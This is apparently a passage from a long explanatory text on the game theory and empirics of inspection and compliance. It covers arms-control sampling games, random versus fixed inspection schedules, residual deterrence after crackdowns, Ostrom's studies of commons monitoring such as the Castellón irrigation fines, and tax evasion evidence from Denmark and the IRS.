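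Partial deletion may also meet the auditor's standard. When 2 percent of the data must be deleted, the company chooses an ε of 0.084. This is stricter than the 0.1 the auditor would order after a failed audit, but the company still has a 40 percent chance of a fine. An auditor could avoid punishing companies that already meet the standard by testing whether ε is above 0.1 instead of whether any trace of the data remains.

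## Few inspections spread over many periods

Even an inspector who makes no measurement errors may have too few inspections to cover every period. If a treaty allows three visits a year, the inspector has to choose when to make them, and the other side can count how many are left. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) modeled this problem as a game in which the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests.

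### One inspection in three periods

In the simplest version, the inspectee wants to violate once and chooses when. The inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in the same period. If the violation goes uncaught, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1, and if it is caught, these payoffs are reversed. Both sides choose at the same time in each period, and the inspectee then sees whether an inspection took place.

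The solution starts near the end. Suppose two periods and one inspection remain. If the inspector inspects now and the inspectee complies, the inspectee can safely violate in the last period. If the inspector waits and the inspectee complies, the inspector can cover the last period and loses nothing. The inspector's payoffs are:

| Two periods left | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
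| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

Each side has to be unpredictable, as in the railway example. The inspector inspects with probability 1/3, the inspectee violates with probability 1/3, and the inspector loses 1/3 on average.

With three periods left, only one entry changes. If the inspector doesn't inspect and the other side doesn't violate, they go on to the two-period game, which is worth −1/3 to the inspector.

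| Three periods left | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | −1/3 | −1 |

Both probabilities are now 1/4, and the inspector loses 1/2 on average. The inspection falls in the first or second period with probability 1/4 each, and in the third with probability 1/2. The inspectee violates as soon as the inspection has been used, and sometimes risks a violation before then. If the inspection is still unused when the last period begins, the inspectee does not violate.

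Von Stengel extends this to any number of periods, inspections and violations. Let *v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) be the inspector's average payoff with *n* periods and *m* inspections left, when the inspectee intends to commit up to *k* more violations. The next violation earns the inspectee *r* if it succeeds. If the inspector catches it, the inspectee loses *br* and the game ends.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
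|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1, *k*) | *br* |
| Inspector waits | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k*) | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k* − 1) − *r* |

The payoff is zero if the inspector can cover every remaining period. If no inspections remain, the inspectee takes every reward it still can. Each game therefore breaks down into smaller games that are already solved. The rewards can differ. For example, the last of several thefts of nuclear material can be worth the most because it completes a bomb.

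The inspector's optimal probability of inspecting doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends, as long as the penalty is proportional to the reward. If the inspectee in the three-period game wants to violate twice, the inspector still inspects with probability 1/4 in the first period, although the inspector's average loss rises to 3/4. The inspector can therefore follow its strategy without knowing whether a violation took place in a period it skipped.

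So far the inspector has been pleased to catch a violation. Under a treaty, even a caught violation is bad news, because it means that the treaty failed to deter. Suppose it costs the inspector half as much as a missed one. The odds of inspection stay the same in each of these cases, but the inspectee behaves differently:

| Inspector in the three-period game | Violation succeeds | Inspector catches it | No violation |
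|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, gains from a catch | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| No commitment, loses from a catch | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Commits to the odds, loses from a catch | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the inspectee complies until the inspection is over, as in Maschler's game, and then violates if any periods are left. On the railway, commitment could end fare dodging because the inspectors never ran out of checks. Here the inspector can run out, so commitment can't end violations.

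A larger penalty makes a violation less likely, because a smaller chance of inspection is then enough to deter early violations, and the inspector can save the visit for the last period more often. With commitment, the chance of a violation is 2/(3 + *b*), where *b* is the ratio of the penalty to the gain. It falls from 50 percent when the penalty equals the gain to about 15 percent when the penalty is ten times the gain. With three inspections in twelve months, the same increase in the penalty cuts the chance from 55 percent to about 5 percent.

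The remaining violations depend on the inspectee knowing that the inspections are over. If it didn't know, inspecting one of the three periods, chosen with equal odds, would deter violations whenever the penalty was at least twice the gain. Remote cameras might hide when an inspection takes place, but the inspectee would easily notice a team of inspectors at its factory.

### When a fixed schedule works

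A fixed schedule would be useless in Dresher's game. If the inspector always came in the second period, the inspectee would violate in the first or third and always succeed.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study a polluter who gains more the longer the pollution goes undetected. The inspector can inspect once during the year and always inspects at the end. If the first inspection is always at mid-year, the polluter can start straight after it and go undetected for six months. If inspections are perfectly accurate, the best random plan picks a date from roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates more likely. That cuts the average time undetected to about 4.4 months.

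Sellers of illegally traded fish exploited predictable inspections in much the same way. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment that varied how often inspectors visited markets selling hake and how predictable the visits were. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement. Freezing it was also more common under predictable schedules and rose from 7.2 percent in the first half of the month to 10 percent in the second, as vendors had more time to learn them.

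Predictable inspections can work when violations last. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle 2021; published version Achim and Knoepfle 2024) shows this for an inspector who can't commit to a policy. (Peter Wagner now publishes as Peter Achim.) In the model, a firm works to keep a plant within the rules. Shocks arrive at random, and each one determines whether the plant complies until the next. Effort makes compliance likely but not certain. The firm always knows the plant's condition and reports it, while the inspector has to pay for an inspection to find out.

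As long as the firm reports compliance, the inspector visits at fixed intervals and charges no fines. A firm that reports a breach pays a fine at once and further fines until it fixes the problem, but it isn't inspected in the meantime. The initial fine is lowest just after an inspection and rises as the next one approaches, so a firm can't save money by waiting to report. If an inspection exposes a false report, the firm pays the maximum penalty. In this equilibrium, the firm always makes full effort and reports every breach.

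In Dresher's game, a violation lasts one period and leaves nothing for a later inspection to find. But a firm that neglects its plant the day after an inspection may still have a faulty plant when the inspector returns. Fixed dates also discourage the inspector from skipping visits because, as with the ticket checks, the firm would notice a missed visit and stop making an effort. With secret random dates, the firm couldn't tell a skipped inspection from one that wasn't due yet.

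How often the inspector must visit depends on how long a breach tends to last. Suppose full effort secures compliance after 90 percent of shocks, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the maximum penalty equals the cost of 50 years of effort. The formulas in the published version then give:

| Average frequency of shocks | Fixed interval, no commitment | Average interval, random dates with commitment |
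|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2 years 8 months | 23 years |
| Once a month | 4 months | 25 years |
| Once a day | 4 days | 25 years |

If shocks are frequent, a firm can neglect the plant and probably recover before the next scheduled visit, so the visits have to be close together. Random dates avoid this problem because an inspection could come at any moment. (An average gap of 25 years would require firms to believe in inspections that many of their managers had never seen.)

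An inspector who oversees many firms can check a fixed share of them at random and publish the results, as the railway could publish its lottery. Achim and Knoepfle give the example of a US Environmental Protection Agency database that listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021.

Even with full effort, the plant is in breach 10 percent of the time in all three rows of the table, although the inspector knows about every breach. The reports are also only as reliable as the inspections behind them. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work for the US aviation regulator. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation put much of the blame on insufficient oversight.

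The result requires both lasting violations and visible inspections. Wagner and Knoepfle contrast it with earlier work by Ben-Porath and Kahneman, in which nobody sees the inspections and an inspector can find a violation only while it is happening. In that setting some violations have to remain, because catching them is the only proof that the inspector is still working, but they become very rare if the parties are patient.

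The inspectee's threat to stop complying after one missed inspection also matters. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) consider equilibria in which both sides respond only to the current state of the relationship, which rules out that threat. In these equilibria, when trust is high, inspections are random and the inspectee makes less than full effort.

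Schedules also have practical advantages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses both periodic reviews of AI developers and unannounced random spot checks. Periodic reviews are easier to plan and let evaluators compare a developer's performance over time.

### One inspector, two firms

An inspector may also have too few inspections because several firms need watching at once. If one inspector can visit one of two firms in each period, visiting each firm half the time deters both as long as the penalty is at least as large as the gain from a violation. With ten firms, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain.

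Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, study what the inspector should do when the penalty is too small for this. Suppose a firm that commits a violation gains 1 if the inspector is elsewhere and loses 0.7 if the inspector is there. Deterring one firm in a single period requires inspecting it with probability 59 percent, so deterring both would require probabilities that add up to 118 percent.

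The inspector can commit to any policy, including one that depends on each firm's record, but none deters both firms forever. In the first period, at least one firm faces an inspection probability of 50 percent or less. That firm can violate once, for an average gain of at least 0.15, and comply from then on. The inspector's harshest response is to inspect it in every later period, which does no harm to a firm that complies.

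The inspector therefore uses the violations it can't prevent as rewards for complying. Both firms start with the same number of tokens. When the inspector visits a firm and finds it complying, that firm gains tokens and the other loses some. The inspector then visits the firm with more tokens less often, because that firm has more to lose from being caught. If the inspector catches a firm violating, it inspects that firm in every later period. Neither firm violates in this phase.

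The phase ends when one firm, purely by bad luck, runs out of tokens. From then on, the inspector visits that firm 59 percent of the time, and the firm always complies. The other firm waits for its next inspection and then enters a repeating cycle. It complies for several periods while the inspector visits it 41 percent of the time, and is then free to violate in a period when the inspector deliberately stays away. If the firms value each period 10 percent less than the one before, the incentives allow about one such violation every eight periods.

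With that discounting, the policy reduces the inspector's expected loss from violations to 0.36. Greenberg's scheme of three audit groups, which relied on very patient taxpayers, leaves a loss of 7.456. The loss would be 20 if both firms always violated. But much of the improvement comes from postponing violations. Once the cycle begins, about 6 percent of opportunities end in a violation, and this continues forever.

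### After a crackdown

Police and regulators often mount a crackdown and then move on. Offending tends to stay low for a while, which the criminologist Lawrence Sherman called residual deterrence. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, explain it by the cost of starting to inspect. A regulator that turns to a new industry may need to hire experts, buy equipment and study the relevant law. Once it has paid for these, it has a reason to keep inspecting even when there is little to find, because if it stopped, it would have to pay again to restart.

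In their model, a regulator earns a reward for each conviction and meets a new firm in every period. Firms differ in how much they gain from an offence, and they learn only about convictions. When firms learn of a conviction, they know that the regulator was inspecting, so fewer of them offend in the next few periods. The longer they go without news of another conviction, the more likely they think it is that the regulator has stopped inspecting, and offending climbs back to its usual level.

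Offending never reaches zero in this equilibrium, even just after a conviction, because an inspector with nobody to catch would save money by stopping, as on the railway. After each conviction, offending returns to a baseline and stays there until the next one.

With the railway's numbers, start-up costs raise that baseline. Suppose each inspection costs 1, a conviction is worth 20, and the regulator values each period 1 percent less than the one before. Without a start-up cost, 5 percent of firms offend. A start-up cost of 5 raises the baseline to 7 percent, and a cost of 10 raises it to about 11 percent, because the regulator needs a better chance of a conviction before it will start.

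A higher start-up cost also makes deterrence last longer after each conviction, but it still raises average offending if inspections are frequent enough. A long quiet spell after a crackdown may therefore mean that the regulator is slow to launch another one.

Publishing every inspection can make this worse. With a start-up cost of 10, offending after a period without an inspection would have to reach 55 percent before the regulator would start inspecting again. Dilmé and Garrett find that publishing inspections raises average offending if the regulator inspects frequently enough. Visible inspections helped in Wagner and Knoepfle's model because the same firm remained from period to period and could respond when an inspection was missed.

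Another explanation for residual deterrence is that people give too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study of British deserters in the First World War, in which executions seemed to reduce desertion slightly among English soldiers even though later deserters were no more likely to be executed. But bias alone can't explain a six-month crackdown in the Georgetown area, where arrests and fines rose sharply while crime fell modestly. A month after it ended, residents still thought they were more likely to be caught. The rise in arrests and fines shows that the police really had increased their efforts, but not that they kept going because of start-up costs.

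Dilmé and Garrett also consider a regulator that cares only about preventing offences and gains nothing from a conviction itself. If it is patient enough, it may still inspect, because each conviction brings a period of lower offending. But in another equilibrium, every firm offends and the regulator never inspects. Firms would ignore a conviction because they would expect the regulator to stop inspecting straight after one, so the regulator has no reason to seek one.

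## Monitoring by the users of a shared resource

The users of many irrigation canals, pastures and fishing grounds watch one another, whereas the inspectors described so far are outsiders. A ticket inspector loses nothing personally when someone rides free, and a regulator who wants convictions may even prefer some firms to offend.

A common-pool resource is one that many people use and that each person's use depletes. If one farmer takes irrigation water out of turn, the others have less. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compares villages in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that have kept such resources productive for generations, in some cases for more than 500 years. In these villages the users, or guards who answer to them, do the monitoring.

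It isn't obvious why users monitor each other. Suppose 100 farmers share a canal, a night's patrol costs 1, and each theft of water costs the other farmers 10 in total, or about 0.1 each. Even a farmer who was sure to catch a thief would spend 1 to save 0.1, whereas the railway checked tickets because a check cost it less than a missed fare dodger. Each farmer would like somebody else to patrol, so nobody does, and everyone steals.

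### The next farmer in line

In the Spanish districts of Murcia and Orihuela, each farmer may open the gate to the canal for a fixed period, and then the next farmer's turn begins. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open a little longer, while the next farmer is waiting nearby and would like to start early. Ostrom points out that each deters the other without making any special effort to monitor.

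Ostrom and Franz Weissing analysed irrigators' choices as games in the early 1990s. A game with two farmers and invented numbers shows why taking turns matters. If the irrigating farmer overruns their turn unnoticed, they take water worth 10 from the waiting farmer. If the waiting farmer is watching, they stop the overrun, and the irrigating farmer loses 5 through a fine and a quarrel. Watching lowers the waiting farmer's payoff by only 0.1, because they have come to the canal anyway.

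This is the railway's game with different numbers. In equilibrium, the waiting farmer watches two turns in three, and the irrigating farmer overruns on 1 percent of turns (0.1/10). Because the farmers take turns, watching takes little effort, and the whole loss from a theft falls on one person, who therefore has a good reason to prevent it. If the waiting farmer can't help seeing the gate, watching takes no effort and the overruns stop.

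Tang and Ostrom, in *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, found that fixed time slots were the only method of sharing water in 22 of 37 irrigation systems. They describe the method as self-enforcing, with little need for supervision, but it works badly when the flow is erratic. On Dhabi Minor, a government-run watercourse, a farmer's slot could fall when the agency had sent no water down the channel. Farmers there were less willing to cooperate because keeping to their slots didn't guarantee them water.

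Other villages chose rules that made violations easy to see. Japanese villages closed their common mountain land except on certain days, so anyone found there on another day was breaking the rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The villagers have to count the cows anyway, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. Judging whether each family was overgrazing would lead to more mistakes and arguments than counting cows does.

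### The fine books of Castellón

Castellón, which organized its irrigation much as nearby Valencia did, has books of fines that survive for 1443 and 1486. Ostrom uses the historian Thomas Glick's work on them to estimate how often farmers stole water. The books record 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. About 42 percent were for trying to get water that the farmer had no right to, which comes to roughly 200 thefts a year. (The others were for harming neighbours in some way, such as flooding a road.)

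About 1,000 households lived in Castellón. If a full rotation of the water took two weeks, each household had about 25 opportunities a year to steal, or 25,000 altogether. The rate of recorded theft was therefore

200 / 25,000 = 0.008,

or 0.8 percent.

The true violation rate must have been higher than the recorded 0.8 percent, because the guards can't have noticed every theft. Ostrom argues that compliance would still be remarkable if the true rate were four times as high. That would make it 3.2 percent, close to London's estimate for fare evasion. If the guards and neighbours noticed only one theft in ten, the rate was 8 percent.

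The number of opportunities is also uncertain. A farmer waiting two weeks for water could perhaps have stolen some on any night. Counting nights instead of turns gives 365,000 opportunities and a recorded rate of about 0.05 percent. The rate per household may be more informative. The books record one theft a year for every five households, so although theft was uncommon, nearly everyone would have known somebody who had been caught.

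About two thirds of those fined in a year appear in the book only once. Chance would produce a similar pattern, so this is weak evidence that a first fine was usually enough to reform them. If 470 fines fell at random on 1,000 households, about 78 percent of the households fined would be fined just once. Repeat offenders were therefore somewhat more common than they would be by chance. Judging by the figures, about ten people a year were fined more than five times, which would almost never happen by chance. Castellón seems to have had many occasional offenders and a few whom small fines didn't stop.

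### Paying the guards

In Castellón, the guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. The accuser received a third of the fine, and the syndic, the official in charge of the canal, received the other two thirds. Japanese villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the common land on horseback in pairs. Ostrom, drawing on research by Margaret McKean, reports that the detectives could demand cash and sake from violators and keep both for their own entertainment.

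The detectives caught the most people just before opening day, when villagers grew impatient to start harvesting, and these catches kept them well supplied with sake. A guard whose only reward is sake has the same problem as Munich's ticket inspectors, because he would lose that reward if everyone complied.

The villages also gave guards reasons to patrol that didn't depend on catching anyone. In some Japanese villages, the job was one of the most prestigious a young man could hold. In others, all the eligible men took turns, so each guard would later depend on the others' patrols. In Valencia, farmers waiting for water could watch the ditch-riders, who patrolled the canals, and a syndic who allowed unfair distribution of water could lose the job.

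Irrigation societies in the northern Philippines, called *zanjeras*, compensate their officials with the use of plots at the far end of the canal, which water reaches last. If farmers upstream take too much, the officials' own crops go dry. The officials therefore benefit most when everyone complies, unlike the Japanese detectives, who received the most sake when people broke the rules.

Users can also abuse their power to accuse one another. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* warns that people may protect their friends, harass their rivals or invent a violation to take revenge. In 1486, one farmer in Castellón accused others of theft five times and faced 13 accusations himself. Ten of these 18 incidents involved the same two families. Such feuds were rare in the records. Farmers can challenge an accusation at Valencia's water court, which has met in public outside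 the cathedral every Thursday for centuries.

### Why the fines start small

Becker's theory suggests combining rare inspections with large fines, but the villages mostly combined frequent inspections with small ones. Although the rules in Castellón allowed high fines, farmers paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the offence and probably with what the offender could afford.

Fines that small can't deter much by themselves. If a farmer gains 10 by stealing water and the fine is 1, the deterrence condition requires a detection probability of 10/11, or 91 percent. If being caught also brings humiliation and a loss of trust equivalent to another 19, the required probability falls to one third. In a village where everybody hears about the offence, most of the penalty may be the damage to the farmer's reputation.

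Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with repetition or seriousness. In the Japanese villages, the detectives might settle a first offence quietly for some sake. The village kept whatever the offender had harvested, and the offender had to pay a fine to get back their tools and horse. FAO adds that if the offence was serious or the apology unsatisfactory, the head of the household or the temple priest might have to apologize and offer a larger fine. The next penalty was ostracism. The other villagers cut off social contact first, then economic dealings if the offender showed no remorse, but they still helped at funerals and fires. The last resort was banishment.

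Ostrom argues that starting with a small fine works better than starting with a large one, because even people who normally obey the rules sometimes break them in an emergency. A farmer whose crop is dying may steal water once. A small fine reminds the farmer that others are watching, while a ruinous one may cause resentment and make the farmer less likely to cooperate. The person imposing the fine may also be in the same position next year and hope for similar treatment.

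Tang and Ostrom note that large fines can also lead to corruption, because officials may use the threat of a fine to extract a bribe. Farmers can then keep taking water illegally, despite the higher fine, as long as they pay the official.

Leniency weakens deterrence in the cases where the temptation is greatest. In Hirano, one of the Japanese villages, a detective found 30 people on the closed commons, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles to support their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but let them donate to the school instead of paying in sake. The penalty showed that the rule still applied, but it was probably too light to deter anyone who stood to lose a crop.

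### Compliance that depends on other people

The political scientist Margaret Levi uses the term *quasi-voluntary compliance* for taxpayers who pay without being directly forced to, though they would be punished if caught evading. They pay as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Enforcement therefore both deters people who are tempted to cheat and reassures the rest that they aren't being exploited.

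Ostrom applies this idea to villages where the users enforce the rules themselves. In effect, each user promises to follow the rules as long as most of the others do, except in a dire emergency. Users therefore need to know whether the others are following the rules, which gives them a private reason to monitor.

Users, unlike the railway, gain something even from a check that finds no violations. A farmer who walks along the canal and finds every gate closed learns that it's still safe to comply. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the others have started stealing, and would lose 30 by continuing to obey if they had. A walk that settles the question is then worth 3 on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs 1.

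However, the walk becomes less valuable as the farmer grows more confident that others comply. If the chance of widespread theft falls to 2 percent, the information is worth only 0.6 and the farmer stays at home. This reason for monitoring can't sustain a permanent state in which everyone is certain that everyone else complies. It works better in villages where droughts, bad harvests and new neighbours keep renewing people's doubts about each other.

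Ostrom also criticizes models of repeated cooperation in which one violation makes everybody stop cooperating forever. In these models, the threat is so severe that nobody cheats, and everyone can see without effort what the others did last time. Neither is true of the villages, where people spend a lot of time finding out who cheated and cooperation survives frequent cheating. Castellón recorded 200 thefts a year, so an agreement like this would have lasted about two days there. Punishment in Green and Porter's cartel is temporary, but it also falls on everyone, because a low price sets off a price war.

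FAO points out that in the simplest models, the only way to punish someone who overuses a pasture is to overuse it too, which damages it further. Fining the offender is less destructive and leaves room for warnings and apologies when someone has made a mistake.

### Two emergencies

During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the commons. Villagers sneaked in at night, cut trees larger than the rules allowed and used forbidden tools. They knew their neighbours were doing the same. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass before it did lasting harm.

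Monitoring in Yamanaka had failed by any count of violations, but the commons survived because people stole out of desperation and tried not to take too much. If most people had treated the widespread rule-breaking as permission to take whatever they liked, the inspectors' silence could have been disastrous. The villagers must have been fairly good at judging each other's motives.

During a severe drought in another village, Shiwa, farmers were tempted to break the dikes and take water illegally. One breach could do great harm, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. Ostrom treats this as a case where full compliance was essential, but doesn't report whether anyone broke a dike.

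Patrols like this solve the problem of who watches the guards, but they take up every man's nights. A village can manage that during a drought, when the stakes are high and the need is temporary. Shiwa's farmers could hardly have kept it up for years, and they probably didn't need to in normal times.

### Fining the whole group

If users can monitor each other more easily than an outsider can, a government may be able to give them a reason to do so. In *Cooperation Against Theft*, Mattoussi and Seabright (2009) study this possibility among Tunisian farmers, who can steal water by tampering with their meters.

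They first consider a central water authority that monitors each farmer. The more a farmer steals, the more likely the authority is to notice, and the fine is proportional to the theft, so stealing a little carries almost no risk. Suppose water costs 1 per unit, the fine is 2 per stolen unit, and each stolen unit adds 5 percentage points to the detection probability. A farmer who steals *a* units gains *a* and expects to pay 0.05*a* × 2*a* = 0.1*a*² in fines. The most profitable theft is five units, which carries a 25 percent chance of detection. Doubling the monitoring halves the theft to 2.5 units, but no amount of monitoring eliminates it. Since monitoring costs money, the authority does best to tolerate some theft.

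The authority can do better if farmers form a cooperative. The authority can then measure all the water that flows to the cooperative and compare the total with the members' meter readings. If some is missing, it fines the cooperative. Members who catch the thief can make the thief pay the fine, and otherwise they share it.

When two farmers share the water, a fine of at least twice the price of water ends theft. A farmer who steals one unit saves its price, but even if nobody finds out who did it, that farmer pays half the fine, which is at least as much. Neither farmer therefore needs to monitor the other. If the fine is between one and two times the price, some theft and some monitoring remain.

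This result avoids the inspector's usual problem because the main meter reveals every theft, without anyone having to decide whether to check. But a larger group needs a larger fine. In a cooperative with 40 members, each would pay only a fortieth of a shared fine, so the fine would have to be 40 times the price unless the members also monitor each other. A leaking pipe looks the same as theft on the main meter, so a fine that large would punish 40 honest farmers for a leak.

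Mattoussi and Seabright tested related predictions on 49 Tunisian cooperatives using data from 2001 to 2003. The cooperatives punished missing water by cutting off the supply for a number of days. Theft was higher in larger cooperatives and where monitoring was harder, as measured by the road distance between the village and the irrigated land. It was lower where punishments were harsher.

They couldn't observe theft directly, so their proxy was the share of delivered water that members' meters didn't record. Some of that was probably leakage. But the missing share varied with the price of water and other incentives, and they doubt that leakage depends on prices.

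### When users hire guards

FAO cites figures from the Philippines showing that users of larger irrigation systems are more likely to hire guards. About 80 percent of systems smaller than 50 hectares had no formal guards, compared with 55 percent of those between 50 and 100 hectares and 30 percent of larger ones. Farmers often patrolled their own canals even when they had guards.

Very small groups can sometimes enforce their rules through gossip. Salmon fishermen in Teelin Bay, Ireland, take turns at the best fishing spots, and nobody has the authority to punish a cheat. FAO reports that violations are rare and slight, because the talk in homes and pubs is enough to discourage anyone from cheating again. Large irrigation systems are often divided into several levels to preserve this advantage, so that small groups of neighbours can handle most day-to-day problems.

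Shui Yan Tang compared irrigation systems with and without guards, mostly in Asia. According to FAO, the survey counted how many had routine compliance, which is a weaker standard than no violations at all:

| Type of system | Systems with routine compliance |
|---|---|
| Farmer-owned, with guards | 13 of 14 |
| Farmer-owned, without guards | 5 of 11 |
| Government-owned, with guards | 7 of 11 |

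If guards made no difference in the farmer-owned systems, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the guarded systems only about 1.4 percent of the time. But villages that can agree to hire a guard may also be better at cooperating in general, which could explain part of the gap.

Tang also didn't control for the size of the systems. This could bias the comparison in either direction, but it more likely makes guards look less useful than they are, because guards are more common in large systems, at least in the Philippines, and the Tunisian results suggest that large groups have more trouble with theft.

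Guards in farmer-owned systems were more likely to punish violations than guards hired by governments. FAO suggests that government guards had weaker incentives. A guard's accountability to the people who need the water may matter more than whether a canal has a guard at all.

### Guards and vigilantes

*Guards vs Vigilantes* (Breen and Tavoni) compares two ways of enforcing limits on a shared resource. In the vigilante version, some users harvest modestly and also punish anyone who takes too much, which reduces their own earnings. In the guard version, the punishers don't harvest and live on a tax that the other users pay. People gradually switch to whichever strategy has been earning more, as in the replicator equations used for the inspection game.

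Suppose 100 villagers share a forest. When everyone harvests modestly, each earns 10. Someone who takes 50 percent more earns 15, and each punisher reduces that person's earnings by 0.5. Without a tax, the gain from overuse is 5, so it takes more than ten punishers to deter it. With a 10 percent tax, the gain falls to 4.5, so ten punishers are enough.

The tax also keeps the number of guards stable. With ten guards and 90 modest users, everyone ends up with 9. If some guards quit, each remaining guard gets a larger share of the tax, which attracts replacements. In the vigilante version, punishers and other modest users earn the same once overuse has ended, so users have no incentive to replace punishers who stop punishing. If the number of punishers fell below ten by chance, overuse could return.

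Both versions can therefore have an equilibrium with no over-exploiters. In the guard version, villagers pay for the guards even when there is nobody to punish, which the railway had no reason to do. But Breen and Tavoni assume that everyone pays the tax and that the guards do the work they are paid for, and a real village would have to enforce both.

Both versions also have a stable state in which everybody overuses the resource and nobody enforces the rules. The guard version can have another bad outcome that is impossible in the vigilante version. Suppose the village has four guards and 96 over-users, and overuse has damaged the forest so badly that a modest user earns 5 and an over-user 7.5. Punishing one offender reduces a guard's earnings by about 0.14.

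| Per person | Earns | Tax | Cost of punishment | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-user | 7.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 4.75 |
| Anyone who switched to modest use | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Guard | 18 (from the tax) | 0 | about 13.25 | 4.75 |

Nobody gains by switching. The guards punish everyone, but too lightly to make modest use worthwhile, and each guard spends most of the tax on punishing 96 people. The villagers would be better off without enforcement, because each would then keep 7.5 from the same damaged forest.

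In this example, the village could end the overuse by doubling the tax. Guards would then earn so much that more people would take the job, until the penalties made overuse unprofitable. A village that saw its guards achieving nothing might well cut the tax instead, which would save some money but leave the overuse in place.

In Breen and Tavoni's model, the number of guards depends on what guards earn. They acknowledge that in many of the documented cases a community authority hires the guards and could limit their number. Such an authority could hire ten guards at once and avoid the trap, if it knew how many it needed.

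### Control from outside

Outside help can make monitoring by users worse. Tang and Ostrom describe the village of Tanrwan in Bihar, India, where farmers already repaired the channels twice a year and patrolled the upper canal to stop others from diverting their water. In 1978 a government agency set up a formal irrigation society there. It required the farmers to line the channel with bricks and adopt an official rotation that didn't suit their land.

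The rotation never worked well. The officials had little reason to release water on schedule, and illegal diversions upstream made the supply unreliable. The farmers delayed lining the canal because they wanted the earth to settle first, but the agency took the delay as a lack of cooperation. Someone later accused the society's leader of embezzling materials, and nobody had kept records that could show whether it was true. The farmers cooperated less in the end than they had before the agency arrived.

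Tanrwan is only one village, and the agency made several mistakes that had nothing to do with monitoring. Experiments can separate the effects better. *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons* (Faysse, 2005) reports an experiment by Juan-Camilo Cardenas and Elinor Ostrom in which people shared a common resource over several rounds. They cooperated better when they could talk face to face between rounds than when an outside regulator audited them at random, even though the conversations produced no commitments that the others could verify.

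Standard theory has trouble explaining this, because an unenforceable promise shouldn't change what a selfish person does. People may use the conversation to judge whether the others intend to cooperate, which Ostrom's conditional cooperators need to know. In many other experiments, players have paid to punish one another, although each would have done better to let someone else pay.

The result doesn't rule out effective outside audits. Whoever carries out the audits, they fail the deterrence condition if they are too rare or the fines are too small, and a stricter regulator might have done better than conversation. Another experiment that Faysse cites found that talking works best when all the users take part, which is much harder to arrange for 1,000 households along a canal than for a handful of people in a room.

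## Compliance records in tax, pollution and arms control

Castellón's records of fines list only the thefts that a guard or a farmer noticed. Finding out how many violations a compliance regime misses requires a second check by other means. Few regimes pay for one, but the Danish tax authority did.

### Income the authority can already see

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Random audits provide information about taxpayers in general, whereas ordinary audits concentrate on returns that look suspicious and so reveal little about everyone else.

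The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income.

The deterrence condition explains the difference between the two kinds of income better than honesty does, since Danes who were simply too honest to cheat would report both accurately. A computer compares each return with the employer's report, which brings the probability of detecting misreported wages close to one. For a plumber with cash customers, the probability may be a few percent. An average audit rate hides this difference and makes compliance look harder to explain than it is.

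People who want to cheat may also choose work that lets them, which would widen the gap between the two kinds of income. The letters avoid this problem because the authority picked the recipients at random. Both the letters and the earlier audits affected how much self-reported income people declared, but neither had any effect on income that third parties reported, because the authority already had those figures.

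Kleven and colleagues also find that higher marginal tax rates slightly increase evasion on self-reported income. In the model of Graetz and colleagues, a higher tax reduced evasion because it made audits more profitable. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Danish estimate compares taxpayers on either side of a jump in the tax rate. If the authority audits both groups about equally, the comparison measures how taxpayers respond to the rate but not how the authority would.

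Even a thorough audit can miss cash that left no trace, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income was probably higher than the auditors measured.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes estimates of the tax gap, which is the tax that people and companies owe but don't pay on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts it at $696 billion, or 15 percent of all tax owed. The agency expected to collect $90 billion of that eventually and lose the other $606 billion. For individual income, the pattern resembles Denmark's:

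| Type of income | What the IRS receives | Share of income misreported | Tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employer's report, and the tax itself | 1% | $9 billion |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and similar | Payer's report | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole proprietors, farms, rents and similar | Little or nothing | 55% | $179 billion |

(Partnership income and capital gains, which third parties partly report, account for another $71 billion.)

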